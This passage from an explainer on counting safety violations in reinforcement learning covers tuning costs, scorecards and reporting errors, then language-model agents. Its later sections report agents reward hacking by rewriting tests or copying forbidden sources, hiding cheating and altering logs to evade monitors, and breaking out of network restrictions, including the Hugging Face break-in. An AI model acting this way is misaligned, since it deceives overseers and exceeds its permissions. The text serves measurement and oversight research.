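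These figures allow a rough check of the Safety Gym results, which were reported without intervals. If each three-seed average there also has an uncertainty of 40%, and the errors are independent, averaging over 18 tasks divides the uncertainty by √18, to about 9%. That is about ±0.02 for each Lagrangian method's cost rate and ±0.03 for the gap between them. The observed gap is only 0.020. The same calculation gives about ±0.04 for the gap in return, and the observed gap is 0.091. TRPO-Lag's lead in return is therefore probably real, but PPO-Lag's lead in cost rate may be due to chance.

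An evaluator can build this uncertainty into the ranking by drawing a new set of seeds at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and applying Ray and colleagues' rule to the averages, then repeating this a few thousand times. Reporting that one algorithm wins in 55% of the draws and none wins in the other 45% is more informative than giving a single verdict. This needs more than three seeds, because three runs give too few different combinations.

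### Violations while tuning

Before training a learning algorithm, researchers have to choose its settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each update. They usually find good values by training many times with different ones, and most published violation counts leave out these runs.

An appendix to *CRAX* describes how the final results change with the settings. On each of three tasks, testing PPO-Lag's general settings took 33 runs of 300 million steps, and testing its penalty took nine runs of 500 million. That is a total of 14.4 billion steps per task, compared with 5 billion in the ten runs behind the main results.

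On Point Goal, where episodes last 1,000 steps, a constant cost of 25 per episode would total 360 million over the tuning runs and 125 million over the reported ones. Counting only the reported runs would leave out about three quarters of the total. Poor settings can also be far less safe than the ones researchers keep. One setting of PPO-Sauté, a method in which the agent observes how much of its cost budget is left, led to final costs between 84 and 102.

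Tuning can change which algorithm wins. On Point Push, in which a robot pushes a block to a goal, FOCOPS earned a reward of 50.3 with default settings and PPO-Lag earned 25.3. Limiting the size of PPO-Lag's updates more tightly raised its reward to 81.2, with a cost of 24.9, still within the limit. FOCOPS also improved with tuning, but its best reward in these experiments was 71.2. *CRAX* uses the default settings for its main results, so FOCOPS wins the task there.

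FOCOPS was also the least sensitive to its settings. An engineer who can tune in a simulator might therefore choose PPO-Lag, while one who has to tune on a real robot might do better with FOCOPS, since it would need fewer trial runs. Both methods' final costs stayed close to the limit across nearly all settings. The experiments record only the final reward and cost, so they can't show which settings led to the fewest violations during training.

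Violation counts can leave out pretraining in the same way. In one *CRAX* experiment, agents trained without any constraint for the first half of their steps, then switched to a safe method. This improved results on a task where a walking robot must step around hazards. A count that started at the switch would miss every violation from the first half.

To include these costs, the evaluator adds up the training cost of every run in the same environment, including abandoned ones. If the engineer behind run A had first tried four other settings, each at a cost of 50,000, the total would be 243,000, and the reported run would account for less than a fifth of it. If the engineer tuned in a simulator and did only the last run on a robot, the evaluator reports the two totals separately.

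### A scorecard for runs A, B and C

The scorecard below shows the results of the three invented runs, using the scores defined earlier. Each run has 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost limit of 25 and no tuning.

| Question | Score | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm did training do? | Total cost | 43,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| | Cost rate | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| | Cumulative violation | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
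| | Mean episode cost in the worst block | 200 | 40 | 50 |
| How fast did the agent learn to be safe? | Stays within the limit from | Block 4 | Never | Never |
| | Blocks over the limit after the first three | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| How safe is the learned policy? | Mean episode cost of the last policy | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| | Mean episode cost one block earlier | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| | Last policy within the limit | Yes | No | No |

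The scorecard has no overall score, because combining the lines requires a judgement about how bad a violation in training is compared with one in use. If the two are equally bad, the safest choice depends on the length of use. Run A's violation total is 18,000 higher than run C's in training but grows by 40 less per episode afterwards, so run A does less harm overall than run C after 450 episodes of use, and less than run B after 100. If training takes place in a simulator and harms nobody, run A is the safest choice from the first episode of use.

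A scorecard for real algorithms needs some lines that the invented runs can't fill:

- the return of the final policy, next to that of a policy that does nothing
- the number of seeds and test episodes, with an interval for each score
- the total cost of the tuning runs
- the shares of violations caused by noise, by ignorance and by what the agent learned
- the number of times a safety filter intervened, if there was one

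### Common reporting errors

A reader can spot many reporting errors from the published tables alone. In the table by Zhang and colleagues, two methods have exactly the same test result on the cube-pushing task, 6.28 ± 4.44, although their training results differ. That could be a coincidence but is more likely a copying mistake. *CRAX* attributes its scores to test episodes in the main text but to training episodes in an appendix. The difference matters because training episodes include exploratory noise and test episodes may not.

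Tasks on which the limit has no effect can also distort an average. Ray and colleagues' formula for the final violation divides by unconstrained PPO's excess over the limit, or by 0.000001 if that excess is smaller. On a task where PPO already complies, a policy one unsafe step over the limit would score a million, and that task would dominate the average.

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Treating an idle agent as a safe one | Low cost next to a return near zero |
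| Leaving out the harm done in training | Every method has a test cost near zero, and the paper gives no training cost |
| Leaving out what the agent learned | A cost rate over training but no test of the final policy |
| Ranking by noise | Two or three seeds, no intervals, or a lead in the third decimal place |
| Treating the limit as exact | Opposite verdicts on costs of 24.9 and 25.1 |
| Including tasks where the limit has no effect | The unconstrained method also meets the limit |
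| Mixing training and test costs | An undefined "cost rate", or two accounts of where the costs come from |
| Comparing runs of different lengths | Different numbers of training steps behind cost rates in the same table |
| Choosing the burn-in after seeing the results | An unexplained cutoff, or a cost curve that doesn't start at step zero |
| Tuning only the new method | A long search for its settings and library defaults for the others |
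| Leaving out violations while tuning | A table of the settings tried, but costs only for the reported runs |
| Copying a result into the wrong cell | Two methods with the same average and the same interval |

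## Violations in the training of language-model agents

The agents in the earlier sections began with no skills, and a simulator marked each of their unsafe steps with a cost. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, already has skills when reinforcement learning begins, and no simulator marks its unsafe steps. Developers first train it to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at long tasks in which it runs code, searches the web or uses other tools.

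A language-model agent starts reinforcement learning with a capable policy. It explores by sampling each word or tool call, so two attempts at the same task can go very differently. The training program scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the training of two large models, in which each update uses 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts. A typical attempt is more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) long.

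Developers usually leave sampling on when they deploy a language model. The replay procedure removes only the randomness that the developer will switch off at deployment, so if the sampling settings stay the same, it classifies every violation as due to ignorance or learning, and none as noise.

Language-model agents are usually trained without a cost signal. In a coding task, for example, passing the tests earns the reward, but nothing marks a forbidden step. Evaluators look for violations afterwards by running extra checks on the answers, having a second language model (a monitor) read the attempts, or reading some of the attempts themselves.

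### When the violation earns the reward

A common violation in this kind of training is reward hacking, earning the reward without doing the task as intended. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model rewrote the function that tested its code so that the checks only printed a message and always passed.

OpenAI found a similar case in its own training while investigating a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Its technical report on the incident describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a weakness in the setup, reached the original and copied it. The copy earned the reward, so training made the behaviour more likely.

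Violations that reduce an agent's reward usually become rarer as it learns. On the cliff grid, the agent learned to avoid the fatal move after one fall. But reward hacking can become more common, because a successful hack raises the chance of another. The violations of the robots that earned more reward by breaking a speed limit followed this second pattern.

Reversing run A, so that its mean episode cost rises from 10 to 200, shows how a rising curve affects the scores.

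| Score | Run A | Run A backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, 100 episodes per block | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| Summed excess, each block counted once | 275 | 275 |
| Mean episode cost, first five blocks | 76 | 10 |
| Mean episode cost without the first three blocks | 11 | 57 |
| Mean episode cost, last block | 10 | 200 |

The whole-run scores are identical. An evaluator who checked the backwards run only during its first half would find a mean cost well within the limit of 25.

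### Hacking rates across training

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports reward-hacking rates for three models in their original form, after training on example answers, and after reinforcement learning in an environment built for studying reward hacking. The test problems came from HumanEval, a separate set of programming tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B hacked 4% of the time at the start and 41% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B hacked 3% of the time after training on example answers and 17% after reinforcement learning, so a check just before reinforcement learning would have found almost no hacking.

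Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded the rate at every step of 325 training runs, in which small models solved programming problems that had known loopholes. They define the onset of hacking as

$$t_\tau = \min\{t : H_t \ge \tau\}, \qquad \tau = 0.5$$

where $H_t$ is the share of attempts at step t that cheat. The onset is therefore the first step at which at least half of the attempts cheat.

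The hacking rate before training did not determine the onset. In some cases, a model that cheated more often at the start took much longer to reach a hacking rate of one half. Changing the order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task or the size of the updates moved the onset, even with the same starting model. Hacking got worse when easy tasks came before hard ones, and the onset came sooner when the model made more attempts at each task.

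Repeated runs with identical settings also differed. Deng and colleagues did ten runs for each of eight combinations of settings and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median onset of the other five. These predictions were off by 23.5% on average, compared with 11.3% for their simulator, which they fitted to ten runs of a smaller model. An evaluator who sees no violations in a thousand steps of one run therefore can't assume that the next run will be the same.

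One half is a late threshold for a safety score, since a run in which 49% of attempts involve cheating never reaches it. Deng and colleagues count the last training step as the onset of such runs, so a run that would have reached one half soon afterwards gets the same score as one that never would have. A threshold of 1% would give an earlier warning. But their runs averaged about 260 attempts per step, and 1% of that is two or three attempts, so the evaluator would have to average over several steps.

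These experiments leave the loopholes open on purpose. *From Rebound to Remedy* notes that developers do not typically let a model overwrite its own tests in production systems. In commercial training runs, engineers close loopholes as they find them, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed. A falling rate of hacking may therefore mean that fewer loopholes remain, not that the model has become less likely to cheat when it can. The training log should record each patch as a change in the environment.

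One way to measure a model's inclination to cheat is to test checkpoints on tasks that have no honest solution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so every passing answer is a cheat and the evaluator can count cheats without a monitor. In those experiments, earlier training meant to shape a model's character did not prevent it from learning to cheat.

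Impossible tasks, like people placed on a robot's route, show what an agent does when it meets a hazard, not how often it will meet one. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved.

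### What a monitor misses

When evaluators rely on a monitor, they measure the share of attempts that it flags, which can differ a lot from the share that contain a violation. If v is the true violation rate, s the share of violations the monitor catches and f the share of innocent attempts it flags by mistake, the measured rate is

$$q = s\,v + f\,(1-v)$$

Suppose that an agent cheats on 1% of its attempts early in training, and the monitor catches 80% of them with no false alarms. The measured rate is 0.8%. If the agent later cheats on 4% of its attempts, but hides it so well that the monitor catches only 20% of them, the measured rate is still 0.8%, even though the true rate has quadrupled.

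Training itself may teach a model to hide its cheating if the monitor's verdict is part of the reward, as Deng and colleagues note, citing Baker and others (2025). OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs to mislead the automated graders. It says that none of the attempts it observed to alter the record of tool use changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. But in an outside review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research discovered a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

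False alarms inflate the measured violation rate. If 0.1% of attempts involve cheating and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest, more than nine in ten flags are false.

Evaluators can measure false alarms by reading a sample of the flagged attempts. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a check of 400 submissions that its automatic criterion had labelled as hacks, and all 400 were hacks. By the bound for zero events, at most about 0.75% of such labels are wrong. Because the sample came only from submissions labelled as hacks, it can't show how many hacks the criterion missed. Estimating that requires reading a random sample of unflagged attempts. Even if all 400 attempts in such a sample were clean, up to 0.75% of the unflagged attempts could still be violations, or about 190 of the 25,000 attempts in one of Xiaomi's training steps.

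A count of cheating should also cover every attempt the agent made, not only those in the training batch. Xiaomi uses a sampler that removes a task from the batch when all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, because such a group doesn't show which attempts were better. If the agent cheated and passed on all 16 attempts, a count of the batch alone would leave out the task with the most cheating.

### What developers publish

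OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident includes an unusually detailed review of training, in which researchers re-examined millions of attempts with improved detection methods. Applying the same methods to a whole run makes violation counts from its early and late stages comparable, which live counts may not be if the monitor improves during the run.

The review found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, the agents also increasingly probed systems outside their task. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, so counting cases without regard to severity would not have shown the change. OpenAI plots the probing and the communication as curves but gives no rates in the text. The curve for probing covers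 only "some part of training".

The numbers would also depend on what counts as cheating. Most of the cases involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want an agent to find shortcuts.

Tests of finished models usually report rates. *SpecBench* (2026) counts an evaluation as reward hacking if the agent improves a proxy score without improving the real result. This happened in 73.8% of evaluations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another. On the first benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 hacked most often of the three models, in 84.0% of evaluations. GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often, in 70.5%, but had the largest average gap between the proxy and the real result. Which model looks safer therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts the hacks or measures their size. Neither score shows when in training a model learned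 to hack.

Results for a finished model also depend on the software around it. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and tools of its public product instead of those of a research test. A result under product conditions is relevant to customers, but it is weak evidence of what the same model might do during training, where those safeguards are often missing.

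Developers also publish individual cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports of unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. In one, models in separate training attempts left each other messages in an internal software store. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI svela 6 casi di agenti AI fuori dalle regole*, OpenAI describes the six as extreme examples, not as an indication of how often such behaviour occurs.

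Anthropic describes incidents in its system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. METR's collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 13 incidents from the Mythos Preview card, seven from the Opus 4.7 card and one from the Opus 4.6 card. These counts don't show that Mythos Preview misbehaves more often, because METR had no record of how many attempts the incidents on each card came from, and Anthropic chose which incidents to describe.

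| Publication | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's incident report | Past training runs, reviewed afterwards | Rates in the text for each stage |
| OpenAI's six case reports | Selected cases from training and use | How often they happen |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | Cases from system cards and other sources, most of them probably from real use | The number of attempts behind them |
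| *SpecBench* | Tests of finished models | Anything that happened in training |

None of these publications reports violation rates for each stage of training alongside the finished model's rate. Outsiders would need both to tell whether the violations happened only during learning or became part of the learned behaviour. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* quotes OpenAI's view that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour in training.

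Raw totals don't give a violation rate without the number of attempts. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and safeguards, and that most of the results are unpublished. Thirty thousand incidents would be 1% of three million attempts but only 0.01% of 300 million.

### A training run that OpenAI stopped

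On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a Press Trust of India story, quotes OpenAI's account. The agent's task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it looked for other routes, found a gap in the network controls and used it to question another company's chatbot. After a test question worked, it sent 18 more.

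The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had written that, after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, the response took about five times as long as planned. The record should list the time from an alert to a stop separately, because the agent can keep committing violations during that time.

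An average over the whole run would hide this event, since one such attempt in a step of 25,000 is a rate of 0.004%. A test of the finished policy would not record it either, because OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. The event matters only for measuring how much harm training did, and a log entry that describes its severity is more useful for that than a rate. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some of its earlier ones.

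OpenAI also said that its reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. A penalty can make the agent less likely to repeat the behaviour, but it comes after the agent has acted, and these questions had already reached another company's service. One attempt can't show whether the agent was likely to do this again. Replays could, but they would have to be run in a sealed copy of the environment, where the gap doesn't lead outside.

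After the incident, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after teams of its own agents had tried to break out of the restricted environments and it had fixed the flaws they found. Violations before and after that date belong to different phases, because the environment changed. The argument that failures in simulated training harm nobody applies to these agents only while the restrictions contain them. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.
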